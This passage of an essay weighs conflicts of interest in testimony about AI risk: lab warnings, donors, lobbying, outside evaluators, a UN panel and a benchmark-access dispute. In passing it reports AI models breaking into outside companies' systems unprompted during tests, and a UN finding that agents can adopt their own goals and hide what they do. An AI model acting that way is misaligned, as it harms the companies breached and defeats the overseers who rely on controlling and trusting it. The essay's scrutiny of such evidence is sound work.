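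A single announcement can include both claims that should be discounted and claims that needn't be. In September 2026, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company that published it, but they can't easily check whether the model found it unaided, because that depends on its training data and what help it had. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) mentions accusations that an apparent breakthrough relied on stolen work by mathematicians.

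Some of the best evidence of what AI models can do came from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test at OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own models, so nobody had to take OpenAI's word that its models could break into a real company.

### Assurances of safety

A lab that calls its models safe is in much the same position as Kehoe when he called leaded petrol safe. After Anthropic's models broke into outside companies' systems during tests, the company blamed the test setup in a letter to Congress and said the incidents were not evidence that the models had the wrong goals. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later backed away from this account.

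Even if the tests were badly set up, that would explain how the models could break into companies but not why they tried to. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies AI oversight, gave a less reassuring account than his employer did. He said publicly that models from several developers had broken into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this".

Not every assurance has failed an outside check. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined one of Anthropic's reports on the risks its models pose. Mowshowitz summarises its review as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk was low. A reader who trusts METR can accept the conclusion, but should do so because of METR's judgement and not the company's report. (Some critics dispute METR's independence.)

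Promises about future conduct need a different kind of caution, since the speaker may be sincere and later change the policy. Anthropic once committed to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough, then dropped the commitment. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend), according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A delay is better evidence than a promise because it costs money, but only Anthropic knows whether it would otherwise have started sooner.

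Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators, such as METR, desks inside the labs. In a later essay, he proposes tests by government agencies or organisations they license. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a licence isn't enough if a lab can still choose and pay its own evaluator. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund would give outsiders more reason to believe the results.

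Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of acting irresponsibly, also said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. This is one of the more credible assurances because he had no obvious reason to flatter the company, although he had spent only four months there and could easily have missed something.

### Hype, distraction and capture

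Critics have three explanations for why a company would warn that its own product might destroy humanity. The first is hype. They argue that if investors believe AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, they will also believe it can do commercial work such as accounting, and will want to own the company that makes it. OpenAI and Anthropic both issued some of their most emphatic warnings while preparing to sell shares.

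The second is distraction. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in weapons. A company may be more comfortable discussing a future superintelligence than the electricity its data centres use or the people its military customers kill.

The third explanation, regulatory capture, is the most developed. A company captures a regulator when the rules end up serving the company instead of the public. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that mandatory audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb and a start-up can't. If an audit cost $10 million, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for half a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that took in $20 million. Product liability, by contrast, would make a company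 pay for the harm its models do, which might be expensive even for Anthropic. The column also points out that Amodei's September essay asks for audits but not for product liability.

The argument fits start-ups better than Anthropic's main rivals. The column names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, but also says Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily pay for audits. And if the rules apply only above a certain model size, as the column predicts, many start-ups won't have to follow them.

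A draft bill that Anthropic shared with some congressional offices is better evidence of self-interest. It would have overridden parts of state law on AI safety, which would benefit a company subject to those laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objects that the federal rules offered in exchange were too weak. But according to Anthropic's head of federal affairs, the draft left state liability law in place. It also aimed to let the government ask a court to block a dangerous model, which would be a strange provision for a company to request if it wanted only to hold back its competitors.

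The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* makes a similar charge from the left. It compares the labs to oil companies such as Shell and Saudi Aramco, which announced support for a global climate agreement in 2015 while the industry kept lobbying against rules it disliked. The comparison is a good reason to be wary of the labs' proposals. But the oil companies were right that the climate was warming, so it gives no reason to think the labs are wrong about the danger.

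None of the three charges shows that the labs' warnings are false. A company that sells nicotine patches profits from warnings about cigarettes, and those warnings are correct. If the charges are right, they explain why a lab would warn of danger whether or not the danger existed. A listener should then ignore the warning and look for other evidence, but shouldn't conclude that AI is safe.

### Alexander's reply

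Alexander answered these critics in October 2026. He argues that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly dumb.

For the first claim he relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The survey belongs to a series that began in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 round gave a lower figure on one version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large numbers.

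Opinion may have shifted between the two rounds, or the wording may explain the difference. In 2022 the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similar disaster from AI in general, but 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that framing effects in these surveys are large and that the surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. These researchers might also be more likely to believe that AI could be dangerous.

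None of these figures shows that outsiders are *as* worried as lab staff, which would require a comparison by employer. AI Impacts says the paper on its 2023 survey examines whether academics and people in industry have different views, but Alexander doesn't cite the result. Even that comparison might not answer the question, because most companies that employ AI researchers don't build the leading models.

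Limited evidence suggests that lab staff may be more worried than outsiders. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Marks said that more senior employees were more concerned. Two people are too few to generalize from. If the difference is real, it may be because staff have seen more capable models, or because worried people join labs.

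Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had just left Google when he began campaigning about the dangers of AI. Alexander adds that the third winner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried about them. Anyone who discounts LeCun's view because he runs an AI company has to discount Amodei's too.

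The survey is still useful to someone who ignores everything OpenAI and Anthropic say, because it isn't company marketing. The typical AI researcher surveyed put the chance of disaster at 5% or more. That estimate may be badly wrong, since nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

Alexander's second claim is well supported for Amodei. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long written debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In February 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and called for governments to regulate it. He had no AI company to protect then, but he helped start OpenAI ten months later and may already have been thinking about it. Alexander also says Altman "lied constantly", so Altman's old statements are a poor guide to what he believed. Elon Musk, who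 now owns an AI company, called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014.

This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares, but his sincerity doesn't show that he is right. The Harvard nutrition scientists had also reached their view before the sugar industry paid them, and their early opinion didn't settle whether sugar was harmless. Money could also have influenced when and how Amodei expressed his long-held fears in 2026.

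Selection can also explain why lab staff agree. Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they worried that OpenAI wasn't developing AI safely, and applicants know this. Such selection can be strong. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees' median estimate of the chance of disaster was about 50%, ten times the figure in the 2023 survey, though the question had changed slightly and two years had passed. A company that attracts worried people will have worried staff even if none of them ever sees a dangerous model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

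Testimony from people who changed their minds is better evidence. Bengio came to say he regretted his life's work, a conclusion he is unlikely to have wanted to reach. It would help to know how many lab employees joined unconcerned and later became worried.

Listeners can use predictions with dates to test an expert's accuracy as well as his sincerity. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei said in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, he said in September 2026 that in six months to a year AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet. If nothing close to that is possible by the end of 2027, listeners will have a reason other than his shares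 to trust his warnings less.

If the labs issued their warnings to win mild rules and a higher share price, they took a large risk, because the warnings brought them trouble. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and in one poll that Mowshowitz cites, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. But companies sometimes make foolish plans, and a plan that hurts the industry can still help one company in it.

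The bigger gap in this part of the reply is that self-interest can bias people without a plot. Coxon described a theory among Anthropic's staff that no rival will be as responsible as they are, so the safest course is for Anthropic to get there first. They may well believe it, but it also justifies their jobs and their shares, and it doesn't follow from the danger alone. Listeners should discount this theory much more than the warning about the danger.

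### Which way does the money push?

Readers can correct for bias only if they know its direction, which isn't obvious when AI lab staff warn of extinction. Such warnings might impress investors and attract worried researchers, but they might also frighten customers and lead to strict laws.

Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, gives some evidence, since it spends 93 of its 335 pages on risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies normally list everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length doesn't prove much. The prospectus also warns that a serious safety incident at any lab could lead to a public backlash, stricter regulation and harm to Anthropic's business.

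Mowshowitz, who thinks the existential risk from AI is real, complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions it only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If executives thought that fear of extinction attracted investors, the prospectus was the place to stress the risk. But misleading investors in a prospectus can be expensive, so executives might avoid exaggerating there and still do it elsewhere.

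Share prices don't settle the question either. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October 2026 to as little as $1.1 trillion in November. In between, the company briefed investors on its finances and the stock market dropped, so it is impossible to isolate any effect of the warnings.

With the numbers from the earlier example of a company's safety expert, a listener starts out 50% confident in the danger. A warning should raise that to 60% if the speakers' interest favours warnings, or to 80% if it favours reassurance. A listener who thinks these two interests are equally likely should end at 65%.

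People who dismiss the labs' warnings as marketing assume the first case, and people who treat them as confessions assume the second, but neither group has shown that its assumption is correct.

### Kokotajlo and Coxon

The direction of a speaker's bias is clearer when the speaker has given something up. Kokotajlo risked $2 million to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, and he is unlikely to have done this to raise the value of its shares. He then started a non-profit that warns about AI, and by Alexander's account he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. His reputation and his organisation now depend on the danger being real, but he acquired these interests after making the sacrifice.

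Coxon's sacrifice was real, but smaller than it may sound. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep). Coxon left after four. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. That is true, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he stood to gain from his own warnings if warnings of doom raise the value of AI companies in general.

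His critics focused on his rank. Axios described him as "a low-level Anthropic employee for all of four months", and Townhall also emphasised how briefly he had worked there. They left out that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Musk calling the affair a "psy op". Musk owns a competing lab, so his motives can be questioned too.

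How much Coxon's rank matters depends on his claim, which was that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A junior researcher who talks to colleagues every day is well placed to know what they believe, and two senior researchers, Hubinger and Marks, supported him in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes Hubinger as saying that Coxon was correct. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Both men still worked for the company and could have lost their jobs for agreeing with Coxon.

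Coxon also said that neither company was acting responsibly. His short stay at Anthropic is a fair objection here, because this is a judgement about whole organisations. He conceded that he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic, which suggests that he was mostly worried about what competition would lead to.

The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted his statement, and groups that share funders with Anthropic helped spread it. This shows that someone planned the publicity, but not that Coxon was insincere, because a sincere person who wants attention would plan it too.

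Giving up money to leave a lab is better evidence that someone isn't motivated by greed than that they are right. The staff most likely to resign are those with the most extreme estimates of the danger, so someone who hears only from them will think lab staff are more alarmed than they are. Alexander counts dozens of people who have left over the dangers or spoken out after leaving, while Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Many of those who stay may be somewhat worried, but not enough to give up their shares, and others may not be worried at all.

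### The staff letter and the interviews

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter. Nolan reports that they called for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors.

So many signatures make it hard to dismiss the concern as one junior employee's opinion. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and colleagues may sign because their friends have. The request was also modest, since a person could want a brake to exist without thinking that anyone should use it yet or that extinction is likely. Even if every signer had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about a quarter of its staff, so a large majority of employees across the labs did not sign. Some of them may have disagreed, and others may have been afraid to sign.

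Recorded interviews with lab employees could help separate these groups. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, released a set in which current and former staff gave their personal views on the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz notes that most such interviews are with former employees. He says labs discourage current staff from discussing the subject, mainly through social pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic.

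He considers this strong evidence against the marketing theory, because a company that wanted to spread fear would let its most frightened employees talk. It does count against the simplest version of that theory, but a company may want its chief executive to deliver a carefully worded warning and not want 5,000 employees improvising their own, as with any other sensitive subject. Hubinger and Marks also spoke bluntly while still employed, so the pressure doesn't silence everyone.

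If Mowshowitz is right about the pressure, current employees publicly understate how worried they are, while the interviews with former employees probably overstate it. Palisade also chose whom to interview and what to release, and it has a view of its own. An anonymous survey of everyone at the labs, run by someone with no stake in the answer, would avoid most of these problems. The labs could easily allow one, and it would show whether few employees share the concerns of people like Coxon or many do but are less willing to leave.

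## Should critics outside the labs be discounted?

People who have never worked for an AI lab don't risk a job or shares there by speaking about AI, but most depend on somebody's money. Donors support many of those who warn of catastrophe, and some of these donors own part of a lab. Investors and chip makers support many of those who call the warnings exaggerated. Some academics have built careers on the view that the argument about extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing.

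### Donors who own part of a lab

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has given about $170 million to AI safety work. According to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal profile, he was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and could make billions from its stock market listing. Friends say he believes that someone who cared less about safety would otherwise have taken his place, and that he hopes to pass the profits on to safety non-profits.

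Tallinn feared AI before he owned shares in Anthropic. He discovered Yudkowsky's writing in 2008. In a 2011 phone call with Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, he put his own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Anthropic didn't exist until 2021, so the shares can't have caused the fear. They could still affect what he says about Anthropic, such as whether the more careful labs should stop or go ahead.

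Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of Karnofsky's charity evaluator and is the other big funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic.

A few donors can heavily influence a small field. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article based on tax filings, reports that revenue at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. It also reports that Open Philanthropy had given Redwood about $25 million in total. The fall in revenue may exaggerate the loss of funding, because charities often record a grant for several years' work all at once. But an organisation that depends so heavily on one donor has a reason to care what that donor thinks.

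A donor can tilt the field without asking for particular conclusions, just by funding people who are already worried. Selective funding had this effect in cardiology. The agreement of ten safety groups that share a main donor is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Some of this money also pays for journalism. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes fellowships from the Tarbell Center, which places reporters who cover AI in established newsrooms. OpenAI complained about an article by NBC, one of the host newsrooms. Tarbell replied that a strict firewall separates its funding from what its fellows write. A firewall can stop a donor from changing a story, but the donor can still pay for more reporters on AI than on other subjects.

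### Money against regulation

Opponents of strict AI laws have at least as much to spend. Compact's *How Trump Can Save the Future* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Silicon Valley was putting more than $100 million into political groups that oppose such laws. The best known is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of its top backers. Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* reports that a rival group expected some of its money from Anthropic's executives and employees.

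The Compact column describes the people who want to slow AI down as mostly everyday parents, child-safety advocates and state lawmakers with few resources. That leaves out Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn alone has given more than the $100 million, though over many years and for research as well as campaigning.

A speaker's industry doesn't always reveal their position. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) lists people linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX among those who want a slowdown, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to press ahead. OpenAI has people on both sides. Brockman funds a campaign against strict rules, while Altman has said he agrees that the industry should pace itself.

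Nvidia's interest is clearer than the labs'. It sells the chips that labs use to train models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its orders. When its chief executive plays down the danger, a listener should discount that more confidently than a lab's warning, because nobody has shown whether the labs' interests favor overstating or understating the danger. If he said the danger was serious, he would be testifying against his company's interest.

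Much of the political money buys advertising, which contains little testimony to discount. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes a 30-second advertisement from the super PAC's non-profit arm. The advertisement urged lawmakers to protect children, jobs and intellectual property by setting standards that let American companies win. An advertisement like that would have run whether or not AI was dangerous, so it should not change a viewer's opinion of the danger.

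### Academics with a different account of the harm

Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, told the Senate banking committee that AI's main danger was economic. In her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, she argued that a few firms control the industry and are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and that the public will bear the losses if these investments fail. Her doctoral research was on the political economy of the technology industry, so her expertise would matter less if the main danger were machines that escape human control.

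Much of her evidence doesn't depend on her word. She says Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. She gives a source for the figure, and anyone can compare it with the companies' accounts. She also concedes that AI firms' revenues are growing quickly, which doesn't help her case. Her statement that AI has mostly harmed American workers and consumers over the past decade is a much broader judgement, and the senators couldn't check it in the same way.

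AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* also objects to the effect of warnings about extinction. It argues that charities' and governments' interest in the subject ended up tying governments more closely to the industry, because companies such as Scale AI helped government safety institutes set their standards. That may be a good reason to change how the institutes work, but it isn't evidence about whether AI could cause extinction.

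*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* is a broader study of the industry's influence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues read 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of tactics that could help companies capture their regulators. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, yet they urge the public to treat it as an emergency. Their counts can't support that, because a tactic's appearance in news coverage doesn't show how often it works. They are more persuasive when they criticise their own field, pointing out that big technology companies sponsor the main conferences on algorithmic harm, including the one that published their paper, and pay salaries to many of the organisers.

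Industry money reaches many other academics. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* examined a meeting on AI that Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, called to hear from academics instead of companies. More than two-thirds of the scholars had ties to big technology companies that Khanna didn't disclose. A committee that excluded everyone with such ties would have few people left to ask.

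### The UN's independent panel

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members include Yoshua Bengio, who is a co-chair, and employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, Secretary-General António Guterres said that all of them would serve as private individuals, independent of any company or government. The National Research Council had said much the same about the industry employees on its study of lead. Members can be expected to act independently after such a statement, but it doesn't change who employs them.

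The UN had few rules to back this up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed procedures and adopted a vague resolution. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, has an assembly of member states that decides its rules on conflicts of interest. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, July 2026) argues that the AI panel's first report left it unclear how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Without independence, it adds, the panel would look much like the many interest groups that already compete to influence AI policy. This gap in the report isn't evidence that a donor or a company has swayed it.

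On 21 September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing.

Bengio's position shows how such ties arise. He leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, which began in 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, also describes his ties to the British government. The government gave Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition because he chaired a safety report the government had commissioned. He also sits on the advisory board of a programme that funds a LawZero project. Kahl complains that nobody seems to have checked how these roles fit together,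 not that anyone broke a rule.

These ties affect the brief's findings differently. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its immediate lesson as a failure of basic cybersecurity. That finding is unflattering to OpenAI, so a donor's stake in OpenAI is no reason to doubt it. The panel was more concerned by its finding that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Safety donors already believed this, so readers have more reason to ask for the evidence. The brief is fairly restrained and doesn't predict a severe loss of control.

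A blogger's objection to the panel's July report may matter more than any of the donations. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* says that the report's claims about the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, relied on two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's programme for using the model. If so, a reader who had already seen Anthropic's announcement learned almost nothing from the panel's agreement with it. Mozilla's post may be better evidence than the blogger allows, since programmers can examine the flaws Mozilla fixed.

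The Irish Council for Civil Liberties proposed a stricter rule for a similar EU panel in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), asking the European Commission to exclude everyone with a conflict of interest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise that would allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group, keeping some of their knowledge while limiting their votes. But a rule about industry ties would not cover a safety donor's influence or a member's loyalty to a government. Such loyalty worried Ukraine when Russia nominated an expert, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

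### A mathematics test with a silent sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch's paper did not mention that OpenAI had supported the project until Epoch added a note after this announcement.

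In January 2025 an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set Epoch held back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. He said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors.

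The concern was that OpenAI could see the answers to a test it was about to take, not that its money had made the problems easier. A funding statement alone wouldn't have revealed that access. A reader who discounted o3's 25% score still couldn't have told whether the model was good at mathematics or had somehow benefited from the access. Testing o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen could help to settle that.

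In April 2025, Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This gave outsiders a figure that didn't come from OpenAI. The figure doesn't prove OpenAI cheated, because the company had tested a more powerful version, with more computing time and on a somewhat different set of problems.

Late disclosure also affects other sciences. In *OpenAI Conference at KITP*, the mathematician Peter Woit describes a 2026 physics conference on AI whose six organisers were all working for OpenAI. As far as he could tell, the only public mention of this was a remark in the opening talk. Woit says he normally objects to explaining scientists' behaviour by their pay, but thought it worth noting here.

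### Evaluators who need the labs' permission

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, but they can't do this properly without access, which a lab can refuse. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had called for labs to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found that many of the organisations' staff had moved between AI companies, safety charities and evaluators. The head of one organisation, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI, a safety funder and two research groups funded by similar donors.

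He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and oil investors' charities paid for the inspectors. The comparison fits the donors' shareholdings but not their beliefs. An oil investor presumably wants a lenient inspector. A donor like Tallinn owns shares in a lab but also thinks its product may kill everyone, so an evaluator might please him by finding danger or by finding none. Evaluators also depend on the labs for access, which pushes them only towards leniency.

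Bak-Coleman has a position of his own, since he calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank". But he cites public sources for the connections he lists, so a reader can check them without trusting him. He doesn't show that any of these connections changed an evaluation.

METR, one of the Forum's members, tests for conflicts of interest among its staff by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a sensible test of credibility, but it can't show whether the assessment is reliable.

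METR says it doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and compute credits. Its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because it drew on confidential information. Readers surveyed by Barrios and colleagues distrusted this kind of approval power more than a large fee.

The effect of such a power depends on how the company uses it. Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw, and an evaluator finds the flaw in 80% of those and never raises a false alarm. A favourable report should then make a reader 83% confident that the model is sound. If the company blocks half of the critical reports, that figure stays at 83%, and a reader who knows that an evaluation took place can be suspicious when no report appears. If the company instead has half of the critical reports softened until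 they read as favourable, the figure falls to 63%. Evaluators could limit the damage from blocking by announcing each evaluation before it starts, but softening is harder to detect. Rules like those in the Gujarat trial would give evaluators less reason to accept such changes.

### Laureates who disagree

The three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics, and Bengio think AI could cause human extinction. LeCun thinks this fear is badly exaggerated, partly because he doesn't believe today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

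A listener might be tempted to count two laureates against one. Suppose each laureate's opinion deserves a likelihood ratio of 4. If the listener starts with even odds, two independent warnings and one denial give

1 × 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4

or 80% confidence that the danger is real. But Hinton and Bengio have worked together and know each other's arguments. If Bengio would have followed Hinton either way, his agreement adds nothing, and the listener is back at 50%. The ratio of 4 is also generous. The three men won the award for making neural networks work, not for predicting what such systems would do to society. If their opinions on that deserve a ratio of only 1.2, even two independent warnings against one denial would move the listener from 50% to 55%.

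Their rank can still rule out some lazy dismissals, such as the claim that anyone who fears the technology, or anyone who doesn't, must not understand it.

Campaigns often add famous names from other fields. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio signed an AI campaign alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. This mixture makes it less likely that one party's ideology explains the signatures, but neither Bannon nor Rice is an expert on AI. The same caution applies to the other side. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner on the UN panel, called for a more nuanced debate. Her prize is a good reason to listen to her on how people argue about AI, but little reason to rely on her about what the models can do.

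At the same event, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations. A prize for past research is least useful as a guide to disputed extrapolations like these.

Yudkowsky has no university degree, but he has persuaded some influential people, including Tallinn. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mowshowitz says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book convinced Greg Casar, a member of Congress, of the risk.

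Yudkowsky's lack of a degree is weak evidence against his expertise, because hardly any universities taught about the dangers of superintelligence when he began writing about them. His record on narrower questions is some evidence of skill. In a written exchange in 2021, he gave AI at least a 16% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Paul Christiano, a researcher with far better credentials, gave it 8%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's forecast by only about 2 to 1, and forecasting a mathematics contest is very different from forecasting extinction. His reputation and his organisation also depend on the danger being real. Readers who can follow his arguments should judge them directly, as he advises, but those who can't have little reason to accept a near-certain prediction of doom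 on his word.

### The same test for both sides

Whether someone warns about AI or disputes the warnings, readers can ask if that person would hold the same position with a different funder, and if anyone can check the evidence without trusting that person.

| Claim | Would it survive a change of funder? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn: AI may well kill us | Yes, he said so ten years before Anthropic existed | Not yet, because it is a forecast |
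| UN panel: the Hugging Face attack exposed poor basic security | Probably, since it embarrasses a company its donors' circle helped to finance | Partly, because Hugging Face has its own records |
| Nvidia's chief executive: AI development should continue at full speed | Unclear, because he has always had chips to sell | Only the facts he cites, not the judgement |
| LeCun: language models won't reach human-level intelligence | Yes, he said so while Meta employed him and was investing heavily in them | Increasingly, as the models improve or stall |
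| Myers West: spending on data centres rose 71% in a year | Yes, she would report the same figure for anyone | Yes, in company accounts |

LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, so he now stands to gain if he is right about them. Someone who considered only this interest would discount his view heavily and miss that he already held it when it was awkward for his employer.

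The funding question tests only whether money changed an individual's opinion. Most safety researchers would probably be just as worried without their donors, and most of AI Now's staff would still distrust large companies. But with different donors, other people might have had those jobs. So even if everyone a listener hears from passes this test, they may not be a fair sample of the people who have studied the subject.

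When the two questions have different answers, the second is more useful. Tallinn is almost certainly sincere, but his sincerity gives a stranger little reason to adopt his estimate. Myers West's spending figures would be equally good evidence if a competitor of the four companies had paid for her testimony.
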